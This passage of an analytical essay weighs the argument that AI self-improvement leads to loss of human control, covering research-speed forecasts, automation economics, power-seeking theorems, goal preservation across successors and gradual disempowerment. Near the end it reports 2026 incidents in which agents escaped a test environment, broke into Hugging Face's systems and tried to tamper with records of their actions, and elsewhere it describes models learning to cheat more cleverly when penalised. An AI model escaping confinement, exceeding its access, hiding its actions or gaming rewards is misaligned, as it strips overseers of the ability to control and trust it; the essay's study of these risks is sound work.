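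OpenAI uses a different scale. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its new models on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that Astra meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and Sol does not. Astra is the first model at this level that OpenAI has released outside the company.

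A High rating means that a model gives researchers a certain amount of help, which is less than the name suggests. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which set out these levels, a model is High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. The next level, Critical, requires fully automated AI research, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. The High rating is consistent with METR's findings at Anthropic, but OpenAI rates its own models, and the rating does not show how much faster the company is improving them.

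### Agents working by themselves

The clearest evidence against autonomy comes from the experiment with unpublished papers that Salvaggio used in his argument about variety. Kirgis and colleagues describe it in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) as two "shadow evaluations". The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the papers' authors rejected both results, which fell short largely because the agents kept pursuing failing ideas. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the evaluations with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

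Two cases are too few to show how often agents would succeed, and the authors may have favoured work that resembled their own. The agents also used weaker models than the ones METR later studied at Anthropic. But the failure is informative because it separates running experiments from judging them, two skills that benchmarks tend to combine. An agent that can write and run any experiment is an excellent assistant to someone who knows which experiments to stop, but without that person it can use up its whole budget on a bad idea. More computing power would let it run more experiments but wouldn't necessarily improve its judgement.

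In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a similar gap inside the laboratories by comparing well-known forecasts with new data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. Some forecasts imply that by 2027 AI will be able to complete tasks that would take a person years. Naam finds that the tasks AI completes in practice are far shorter, and that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than the forecasts predicted.

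Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that can be graded automatically, while real work is messier. METR's assessment has the same limitation, which is why it refers only to well-specified tasks. Naam's evidence doesn't refute the doubling at Anthropic. He used little or no Anthropic data, because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's, and AI assistance can speed up a company's progress even if its agents still can't finish long projects by themselves. His evidence is a much more serious challenge to the view that rising benchmark scores prove agents will soon be able to finish such projects.

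### Forecasts of automated research

METR's report led many people to expect automated AI research sooner. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck. He quotes Todd, who extended Anthropic's index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to full automation by the end of that year. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. Clark is somewhat more cautious, putting the chance at 60% or more by the end of 2028.

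If Claude's share in the index kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100% in early 2028. If it followed an S-curve through the same two points, it would pass 90% by February 2027. Both dates are less reliable than they look because they assume that the remaining research is no harder to hand over than the part Claude already leads. The shadow evaluations suggest that it is harder if it consists largely of choosing problems and abandoning failed ideas.

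Recent forecasts have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's central estimate. By that measure, he says, the industry is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development. But Naam finds that OpenAI's agents are far behind the same scenario in the length of real tasks they can complete, and he believes that more recent forecasts from the AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, also overestimate progress.

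Both can be right, because Mowshowitz is comparing the speed of research and Naam is comparing the independence of agents. The scenario assumes that the two rise together, but in 2026 research sped up while agents still needed a lot of direction. If that continues, a laboratory could have years of unusually fast progress with people still choosing what to work on. The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 become much more plausible if agents learn to choose well. Naam's data show no sign of that yet, but they come from OpenAI and Google, and METR heard about "signs of life" at Anthropic.

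## From automated AI research to automating everything

Step 3 is the claim that if AI takes over AI research and progress then accelerates by itself, the resulting systems could do all human work. People often assume this without arguing for it. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which raise output in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities feed back into AI research, so that research could accelerate for years while AI got better at nursing or plumbing at an ordinary pace. They think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything.

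Some fields also give slower feedback than others. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that an AI agent can quickly test a change to its own software and learn from the result, whereas progress in biology may depend on slower, noisier and more expensive experiments. AI could still catch up suddenly in the slower fields. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a narrow system that, while being optimized for benchmark scores, discovers an algorithm that learns from very few examples. Such an algorithm might help AI learn almost any job, but nobody knows how likely that discovery is.

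### Ability, cost and use

"AI will automate everything" could mean that AI could do every task, that it would be cheaper than a person at every task, or that it will actually do every task. Full automation in step 3 requires the first two, but not the third. Cunningham and colleagues note that even if AI could do all AI research at the same cost as people, people might keep their research jobs because of regulation or slow adoption.

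A surgeon's work shows how one of the three claims can be true without the others. Reading scans and planning an operation are mostly thinking, but cutting and stitching also need a machine with very good hands, and an AI can't practise on patients as freely as on code. Such a machine might still cost more than a surgeon, especially for rare operations. Even if it were cheaper for every operation, the law might require a surgeon to supervise it.

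A judge works mainly with words, so AI might write good judgments very cheaply long before it could perform surgery. But a judgment binds people only because the law gives the judge authority, so AI could not decide cases until a legislature allowed it to, even if it wrote better judgments than every judge in the country.

It is hard to say what a live musician's task is. Recordings have supplied music cheaply for generations, yet people still buy concert tickets. If they are paying to see a person play, no machine can do the job, however good it sounds. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, suspect that people who expect customers to reject AI's products aren't taking seriously the idea of an AI that can flexibly replace human workers. This answer is more convincing for accountants than for violinists, whose audiences may be paying to see a human.

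Full automation removes a shortage of workers without removing the other limits on production. Machines might eventually do all the work in a copper mine, and do it more cheaply, since hardly any customer cares who dug the copper. But replacing every miner would not put more copper in the ground, and a new mine would still take years to open.

Cost also depends on how many AI workers the available chips can run. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force. If human-level AI had arrived then, its owners would have used it for the most valuable work, and people would have kept many other jobs even if AI was better at them.

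That scarcity might not last. *From AGI to ASI* conservatively estimates that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. If this continued, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. Today's AI abilities would then become a cheap commodity even if the best models stopped improving. This applies to work an AI can do on a computer. Replacing a surgeon or a miner also requires a robot, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an advanced industrial robot for a job like spot welding at around $100,000.

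### Software, chip design and chip production

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, who study the possible effects of advanced AI, distinguish three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI. The loops differ mainly in how much they depend on the physical world.

In the software loop, AI writes better algorithms, and the improved AI writes better ones still. This requires chips, electricity and time for experiments, but no new factories. Chan and colleagues note that developers can put an improved system to work on its successor almost immediately. Training a new model can take three months or more, though repeatedly improving an existing model might be quicker. Each cycle of the software loop could therefore take months, or less if developers find a way to avoid long training runs.

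In the chip-design loop, AI designs better chips and then runs on them while designing the next ones. AI might eventually design chips very quickly, but a factory still has to make them, and someone has to install them in data centres. If that takes a year, each cycle takes at least a year, however good the AI is at design. Some improvements also need new manufacturing equipment, which Ord estimates can take decades.

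In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, along with the power stations and mines that supply them. This loop needs more land, materials, construction equipment and physical work than the other loops. Chan and colleagues say that hardware improvements typically wait on manufacturing and construction that take years. But this loop depends least on new ideas, because building a second, identical factory doubles production without any new discoveries.

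The loops can also strengthen one another. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could, in principle, cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. But the software loop could run many times before the first new factory opened. The world might then have extraordinarily capable AI but roughly the same robots, mines and operating theatres as before.

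### Why the last tasks matter so much

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat production as limited by its weakest links. They build on the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that when one sector becomes much more productive, its goods get cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. This is why farming is now a very small part of a rich country's economy. The slow sectors take up a growing share, so they increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites research on US data which found that uneven innovation across sectors has slowed productivity growth.

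Bottlenecks limit the whole economy in the same way they limit research. Suppose a product takes ten hours of work, and AI does nine of them instantly and for free. The same workforce can make ten times as much, but no more, because each product still needs an hour of a person's time. Even the tenfold gain assumes that everybody can do the remaining work. If the remaining hour requires a surgeon and the people with spare time are accountants, output rises much less.

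The tenfold limit is strict only if every product needs the same amount of human work as before. In practice, plenty of one thing can partly make up for a shortage of another. For example, a hospital with unlimited free scans might catch more diseases early and need fewer operations. Erdil and Besiroglu have a formula for this. If AI does its share of the work for free, output rises by a factor of

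(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ)),

where *f* is the share of tasks left to people and σ is again the elasticity of substitution, this time between tasks.

| Tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = ⅓ | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |

Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range for σ of 0.45 to 0.87, which would make the gains very large even with 10% of tasks not automated. But that range describes how easily machines and workers have replaced each other across the US economy. Nobody has measured how easily unlimited legal research replaces a judge. Assuming that AI's work is free and unlimited is also generous. If AI added only nine times as much effort as people already supply, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated.

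In one of Aghion and colleagues' simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, until people have almost nothing left to do. Growth still settles at a steady rate, and workers receive about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks they perform are essential and expensive. An economy could therefore be very close to full automation without growth exploding. Similarly, real machines calculate about 100 billion times as fast as they did in the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated.

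This result depends on σ being below 1. Aghion and colleagues show that if σ equals 1, automating a large enough share of tasks can produce infinite growth even while people do the rest. They consider a value below 1 more natural, partly because a value above 1 would allow growth to explode without any automation.

They also consider an AI whose intelligence explodes while physical work remains essential. The direct effect on output could be modest, but the indirect effect could be enormous if the AI invented much better ways to do physical work, for example by designing cheap robots that could build other robots. Some limits, though, are laws of nature that no amount of intelligence will change. For instance, power stations can turn only part of their heat into electricity.

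The same arithmetic gives a reason to expect sudden growth later. Suppose that AI takes over 1% of today's tasks every year, does them for free, and σ is 0.5. Automating the first half of the tasks takes fifty years and quadruples output, or about 2.8% growth a year. Going from 90% to 95% also quadruples output but takes only five years, so growth is about 32% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to argue that slow automation need not prevent explosive growth. *From AGI to ASI* adds that the pressure to automate the tasks that still need people would increase, because those tasks would be holding everything else back.

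It matters which tasks are automated last. A shortage of violinists doesn't stop anyone from building a chip factory, though people might spend a growing share of their income on concerts. But a shortage of copper, or of officials allowed to approve new mines, could hold up hundreds of other industries.

### The case for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world economic output rising more than 30% above its previous peak in a year. That is about ten times the usual growth rate in rich countries. They estimate a roughly even chance that widespread automation will cause it by the end of the century.

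Their main argument starts from *r*, the return to research, which they take to be only about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole. That is far below the threshold of 1 that AI software would have to pass on its own. But if AI can do all the work, the economy can also use its output to buy more AI workers. Doubling its machines and AI workers doubles its output. Doubling research effort as well eventually improves technology by about 25%, so output rises 2.5-fold. The extra output pays for still more machines, AI workers and research, and growth accelerates.

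Today, investment cannot double the number of human workers. If labour accounts for 70% of production, doubling machines and research but not people raises output by only about 54%. Full automation would remove this limit, and growth could accelerate even if some other inputs stayed fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that it would do so if doubling everything that can be built raised output by a little over 60% at the existing level of technology.

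Their other main argument doesn't require better technology. They estimate that the hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000 per AI worker. In their model, an economy that invests 20% of its income could then build AI workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. Many countries already save 20% of their income. But the estimate of the brain's computing power is very uncertain, and at ten times the cost, which is within the range they consider, explosive growth looks unlikely until hardware gets cheaper. They also leave out the price of robots. If every AI worker needed a $100,000 robot, the economy would have to invest more than 80% of its income. Many AI workers would need no robot, and mass production could make robots much cheaper, but the calculation supports explosive growth in office work more strongly than in mining.

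A serious objection is that production needs inputs that nobody can quickly increase. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that people have built on only about 1.5% of habitable land, and that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. This shows that the ultimate limits are far away, but not that people could expand mines and power stations by 30% a year, or would want to. Their best evidence on how fast people can build is China, whose economy sustained growth of around 10% a year and at times reached about 15%. Explosive growth would require the whole world to grow at twice that peak rate, though with help from AI.

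Another objection is that AI may remain too unreliable to work unsupervised. If people had to keep 25% of tasks for this reason and σ were ⅓, the table gives an eightfold increase in output. Over forty years, that is growth of only about 5% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think these values are unfavourable but not absurd. They conclude that each objection is unlikely to block explosive growth by itself, but accept that they are stretching economic models well beyond the conditions anyone has tested them under.

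### Invention, application and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that invention, application and adoption move at different speeds. An AI that can recognise tumours better than any doctor is an invention. Application means turning it into a product that works with hospital records and satisfies regulators. Adoption is slower still, because hospitals have to buy the product, retrain their staff and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. On this view, AI may turn out to be a "normal technology", which *From AGI to ASI* describes as one whose effects are profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt.

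Their argument is compatible with very fast invention. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Hospitals might not change nearly that fast. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion very seriously, accept that even AI far beyond human ability might not greatly accelerate technology, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval take time.

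The comparison with earlier technologies has a weakness, however. A factory that bought electric motors still needed people to reorganise the work around them. An AI that could do any office job could also write the software that connects it to a hospital's records, prepare the application to the regulator and train the staff. This would speed up adoption considerably, but less so where the delay comes from waiting for patients' results or from people deciding whom to trust.

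Erdil and Besiroglu also doubt that governments would hold back a technology with such large rewards. From the 1780s, England tried to protect its industrial lead by banning the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. People smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and by the 1840s the country had given up. This is good evidence that profitable technologies are hard to keep from spreading abroad, but weaker evidence that a country can't reserve certain domestic jobs for humans. A rule that only human judges may pass sentence is much easier to enforce than a ban on carrying blueprints across a border.

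Evidence from 2026 shows a wide gap between what AI can do and what firms have gained from it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and others, in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is less than half a percentage point a year, while explosive growth would require over 30% a year.

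These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view well, but they don't rule out a later surge. AI tools were much weaker for most of the period the executives were describing than they are now. Growth also looks ordinary for decades in the example where 1% of tasks are automated each year. Executives may also miss benefits that don't appear in their accounts. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that chatbots are worth substantially more to their users than AI companies earn from them. The survey is strong evidence that adoption has been slow so far, but only weak evidence about what happens once AI can do a whole job without help.

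AI companies are an exception. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code approved at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. A laboratory can use its own models before anyone else has access, and it doesn't have to persuade a hospital or a court. The software loop could therefore speed up while most of the economy barely changed.

Slow adoption would still limit the laboratories' income. Their revenue has roughly tripled each year, but their investors are counting on other firms to buy much more AI. Public opposition can also slow the laboratories down. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They argue that if compute remains important to progress, even small obstacles to selling AI will reduce how much compute the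 laboratories can afford.

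## Why self-improvement could end human control

Even if AI could do all human work, people might still decide what it does. Step 4 of the argument is that people would lose this power, which could happen in four ways. If AI builds AI, AI research could outpace the people who check it, or faults could pass from one generation of AI to the next. AI systems could also pursue goals that conflict with ours, or institutions could stop needing people, even if AI progress never accelerated.

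### Speed

Suppose a laboratory takes six months to check a new model for dangerous behaviour. If its research now runs ten times as fast as before, it makes as much progress during the check as it used to make in five years. By the time the reviewers finish, the model they checked may be several generations out of date. To fall no further behind than they did before the speed-up, they would have to finish in about 18 days.

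Chan and colleagues give this kind of mismatch as the first of three warnings. Their group of 22 includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. They calculate that research could become ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation, if the return to research stays between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appears. Society would then have less time to adapt, especially where AI speeds up a threat more than the defence against it. In computer security, attackers and defenders both work in software, so they might keep pace with each other. In biology, AI could help design viruses and vaccines equally quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

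Speed is dangerous only if developers keep going before reviewers have finished with the latest model. A laboratory could avoid the danger by pausing after each model until the review was done, but it would have to stop using the model internally too, since the riskiest use in this scenario is building the next model. A laboratory that paused would also risk falling behind its competitors. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, describes another risk of waiting in an interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026). He thinks there is a good chance that a very powerful model would leak or be stolen while its developers held it back.

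The best objection is that AI can speed up the checking as well. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ajeya Cotra argued for a plan to redirect AI labour towards the problems that AI creates. This would help, but perhaps not enough. If AI does half of a six-month review ten times as fast and the other half still depends on human judgement, the review takes 3.3 months. In that time, the laboratory makes as much progress as it used to make in almost three years. To speed up the review much more, people would have to let AI judge AI, and Chan and colleagues regard reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem.

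People can also fall behind AI systems without losing control of them. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability-control gap" between what AI systems can do and what people can do to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They point out that the gap can widen while existing safeguards still have some margin, or stay the same when it is already too wide. So faster improvement leaves less time to fix a fault, but people would lose control only if there were a serious fault to fix.

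### Goals

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. For example, a chess program searches for moves that lead to a high score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program searches just as well, but now finds the quickest way to lose. By analogy, we can't assume that an AI will share our values just because it is intelligent.

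The thesis is only about what is possible, so we can't use it to predict which goals training will produce or to explain why an unusual goal would be dangerous. An AI whose only goal was to prove theorems, for example, might seem harmless.

Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain the danger. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that, unless its designers took special care, even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012, arguing that whatever an agent's final goal is, it will usually do better if it survives, keeps the same goal, becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires more resources. The theorem prover could benefit from more computers, and it would prove nothing if people shut it down, so it could come into conflict with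 people without any hostility towards them.

For self-improvement to end human control, a system would also need goals that extend far into the future, a reason to take power rather than cooperate, and the ability to succeed. Its goals would have to conflict with what people want, which could happen if training rewards the wrong thing. In his Hinton Lectures (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026), Christiano argues that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that if developers punish only the power-seeking they notice, they may reward a system for seeking power where nobody is watching.

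Today's models mostly behave well, which is some evidence against losing human control. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disagree about how much we can infer from this about future systems that greatly outnumber and outthink people. Today's good behaviour is weaker evidence about systems that could get away with behaving badly, because a model that people can easily correct has reason to cooperate whatever its goals are.

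### The power-seeking theorems

Bostrom's argument is informal, but part of it has a mathematical version. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose among nine others. Each of the ten outcomes gets a random score between 0 and 1. The highest-scoring outcome is among the nine 90% of the time, so an agent that always picks it will usually stay on, even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving. Staying on also gives the agent more power, in the sense that it can get an average score of 0.9, compared with 0.5 if it switches itself off.

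*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) proves a general version of this claim. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. In a wide class of environments, the best policy for most goals moves towards states with more power. "Most" here means that if we take any list of scores and shuffle them among the outcomes in every possible way, most of the shuffled lists favour keeping more options open.

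The theorem is about perfect agents with arbitrary goals, but real AI systems aren't perfect and their goals aren't arbitrary. Later results extend it to some imperfect agents and to agents that learn their goals. The assumption of arbitrary goals is the bigger problem, because developers don't shuffle scores at random and could deliberately train a system to switch itself off when asked. In the example, they would be trying to produce one of the 10% of cases in which switching off is best. The theorem shows that this takes deliberate effort, but not that the effort will fail. Critics also point out that the proofs don't generally cover environments where chance affects the outcome or where an agent can undo what it has just done.

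In two papers, Thorstad objects to how people use these results. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises five challenges to the leading theorems. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that neither the theorems nor the usual informal argument establishes instrumental convergence in the strong form that the case for catastrophe needs. It is close to obvious that some extra computing power would help with most goals. The claim that most AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity is much stronger, because doing so carries risks and drawbacks that a modest request for more computers does not.

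In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the thesis by giving an agent random desires and asking which choices it becomes more likely to make. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and having more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that his results only weakly support the prediction of catastrophe.

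Part of this disagreement is about whether to compare whole plans or their first steps. Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible plans, and 900 of them begin by improving its technology. If its desires are random, each plan is equally likely to be the best, but there is a 90% chance that the best plan begins with better technology. Someone who compares only whole plans will see no bias and miss this pattern. The theorems don't show whether real plans are like this, which is an empirical question.

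Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds a gap at an earlier stage. Bostrom's argument depends on some steps "promoting" almost any goal, so it needs to define promotion. If promoting a goal means making success more likely, we still have to specify the alternative we are comparing against. Getting more computers may help our theorem prover compared with getting none, but not compared with spending the same effort on a better method of proof.

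*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends part of the thesis. It argues that power is a convergent goal in some sense, but that this often predicts nothing, because many options can't be ranked by power. For example, whether a large budget or access to important decisions gives an AI more power depends on what it wants to do. The thesis is more useful for prediction when an agent has a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal. Step 4 therefore depends partly on the earlier steps, because a system roughly as capable as its rivals will rarely get such a chance, but one that has just gone through an intelligence explosion might.

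The theorems therefore support the modest conclusion that developers can't assume an AI will accept correction unless something in its goals or circumstances makes it do so. How hard that is to arrange depends mainly on training. Turner gives AI catastrophe a 25% chance, according to Shapira in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. He also thinks that alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, is going better than expected.

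### Succession

If AI systems design their successors, a small error in one system's aims could affect every later system. Suppose each generation preserves 99% of what its developers wanted. About 61% would be left after 50 generations, and about 37% after 100.

This calculation assumes that the errors all push in the same direction and that nobody corrects them. If they push in random directions, they partly cancel, and after 100 generations the total is typically about ten times the size of one error. If checks remove half of the accumulated error in each generation, the total never reaches twice the size of one error. A long chain of successors will therefore not necessarily drift far. The danger is greatest if the errors also weaken the checks, for instance when a flawed model writes the tests for its successor.

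Chan and colleagues' second warning is about the loss of oversight. As people do less of the research, they lose chances to notice faults and the expertise to fix them. A system with the wrong aims could also "poison" the development of its successors. It might do this on purpose if, as Omohundro and Bostrom argue, agents have reason to preserve their goals. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems would expect a successor with a different goal to prove fewer of them, so it would try to pass on its own goal, whether or not people approved of it.

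The same reasoning provides the best objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a new model will have the intended goals, and an AI only slightly better than human researchers might not know either. In that case, it would have reason not to build a more capable successor, just as people do. If every sufficiently capable system refused, the explosion would stop before it got far.

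I wouldn't rely on this objection, though, because a laboratory could retrain the system or give the work to another one. An AI that expected people to replace it anyway might prefer a successor it had helped to shape. A system that had learned only to finish its current task would have no reason to refuse the work, since it wouldn't care what later systems did. The objection is stronger against a single agent that improves itself in secret than against a company that trains many models.

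*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges the assumption that both sides share, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Someone who stops wanting to be a pianist, and so stops practising, isn't neglecting anything her current goals require. An AI that changed its goal would be in the same position. If this is right, an AI has one less reason to pass on its goals and one less reason to refuse to build a successor. However, an AI might still preserve its goals because training happened to favour systems that do, and Gallow's results suggest that even random desires can produce a bias towards preserving goals.

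### Gradual handover

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. If AI could fill these roles more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want.

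If a government raised most of its revenue from AI companies and relied on machines for its police and army, a general strike or a tax revolt would hardly affect it. People might still vote, but they would have fewer ways to make the government respect the result. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that losses of human influence in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

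Each decision to hand work to AI might be reasonable by itself. A finance ministry might let AI draft the budget because the AI's drafts were better. After twenty years, the ministry might have nobody left who could tell whether a draft was wrong. No AI has to misbehave for this to happen. But the argument holds only if institutions hand over almost all important work, so it depends on nearly full automation, though that automation could arrive slowly.

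Sienicki and Sienicki accept that such a process is possible but say that delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment. People may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They define disempowerment as permanent only when no realistic way to restore human influence remains. The budget ministry could keep training some officials and have them draft a budget without AI every few years. This would cost much less than trying to regain the skill later.

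The political influence of pensioners, who do little paid work, doesn't show that people would keep their influence if institutions needed hardly anyone. Pensioners live in countries that need the work and loyalty of younger people, who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. No country has yet been without that need. Rules and habits might still protect people for a long time, but people would have little bargaining power if someone wanted to change the rules.

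Chan and colleagues' third warning is that an intelligence explosion could erode checks on power within and between countries. If AI ran the main functions of a state, a small group of people would need much less cooperation from others to seize or keep power. Stephen Casper, a researcher in AI governance, worries less about a rogue superintelligence than about a handful of companies controlling very powerful AI and enfeebling the public, as Shapira reports in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*. Better alignment would not prevent this, because AI that reliably obeys its owners makes them more powerful. Casper even opposes research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals.

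### Yampolskiy's impossibility claim

Roman Yampolskiy thinks that nobody could control a general superintelligence for long. In a September 2026 interview on The Great Simplification, he compared the attempt to building a perpetual motion machine. A "perpetual safety machine" could never make a mistake, even as the AI improved itself, dealt with malicious users and came under attack from hackers. No complex software has ever been that reliable. People often quote him as putting the chance of human extinction at 99%, but he says this figure is just another way of stating his claim that control is impossible.

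He supports the claim with an argument about testing. A program that books flights can fail in a limited number of ways, so its developers can check that it never schedules a departure after the passenger has to arrive. Nobody can list in advance the ways in which a system that discovers new physics might cause harm. Like Vinge, he thinks that confining such a system is only a temporary safeguard, because its output can influence the people who read it.

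This is a good argument that nobody can guarantee perfect safety. It doesn't show that people will lose control, because they are still in control if they can correct an AI's mistakes or switch it off. To show that, Yampolskiy also has to claim that some mistake will eventually be impossible to correct.

A risk that is never zero doesn't make an uncorrectable failure inevitable. If the chance of such a failure were 1% every year, the chance of getting through a century without one would be about 37%. But if the chance started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk over all future time would be just under 2%. The long-run risk depends on whether safety improves faster than the danger grows. Comparing permanent control of AI to a perpetual motion machine assumes that such control is impossible. A perpetual motion machine would break a known law of physics, but nobody has found a similar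 law that rules out control.

Yampolskiy has a better argument, based on relative power. He points out that we have never learned to make people safe either, despite laws, morals and lie detectors. We manage because people have roughly similar abilities, so a group can restrain a dangerous individual. That wouldn't work against something a million times more intelligent. This is a strong reason not to build such a system before we know how to control it, although it doesn't prove that we could never learn how.

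### The incidents of 2026 and Christiano's estimate

In 2026, AI agents at more than one company did things they were not authorised to do. In the most prominent case, OpenAI agents escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing them, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

These incidents show that existing agents sometimes pursue a task in ways their developers don't want, and that safeguards can fail to stop them. This makes the argument about goals less hypothetical. Yampolskiy thinks the Hugging Face case confirms his 2012 prediction that AI would escape from any confinement, but the failure of one test environment is weak evidence about better ones. The incidents also don't show that the agents had lasting goals of their own or wanted power for later use. The agents didn't design a more capable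 successor, so the incidents provide no evidence about succession.

Christiano thinks the Hugging Face incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. He fears that humanity might not recover from a similar incident with much more capable models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, agrees that such an incident could escalate but lists several ways it might not. The AI might stop caring once it got the score it wanted, decide that the risks were too great, or give itself away while people could still stop it.

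Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them would have no more success than one person trying to stop the US military. In the interview with Patel in November 2026, he said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that it would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. In his lectures he put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50% if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way they could. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

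Christiano acknowledges that no quantitative model or set of comparable cases supports any particular number, and that every estimate is a subjective opinion. His figures are still worth taking seriously because he helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots and led AI safety at a US government institute.

Christiano's one-year estimate also depends on step 2. He gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his 10% risk estimate implies that a takeover would follow superintelligence at least 30% of the time. Erdil gives only about a 20% chance that AIs will surpass every human expert before 2029, let alone within a year. Someone could therefore accept all of Christiano's views on control and still put the risk for the next year much lower.

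## Whether this outcome is the default

Step 5 of the argument is that AI development leads to a loss of human control by default. People use "by default" in at least three ways. Some mean that the loss of control is technically unavoidable, whatever anyone decides. Others mean that it is likely, given what companies and governments currently stand to gain. Step 5 claims only that we should expect it unless someone acts to prevent it.

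Evidence about incentives can't show that an outcome is unavoidable, because people can change incentives. In the early 1980s, companies had good commercial reasons to keep selling CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and anyone who studied those reasons could have forecast growing damage to the ozone layer. But in 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to cut production, and they later phased the chemicals out almost completely. Similarly, if laboratories race because they benefit from it, reducing the benefit would give them less reason to race.

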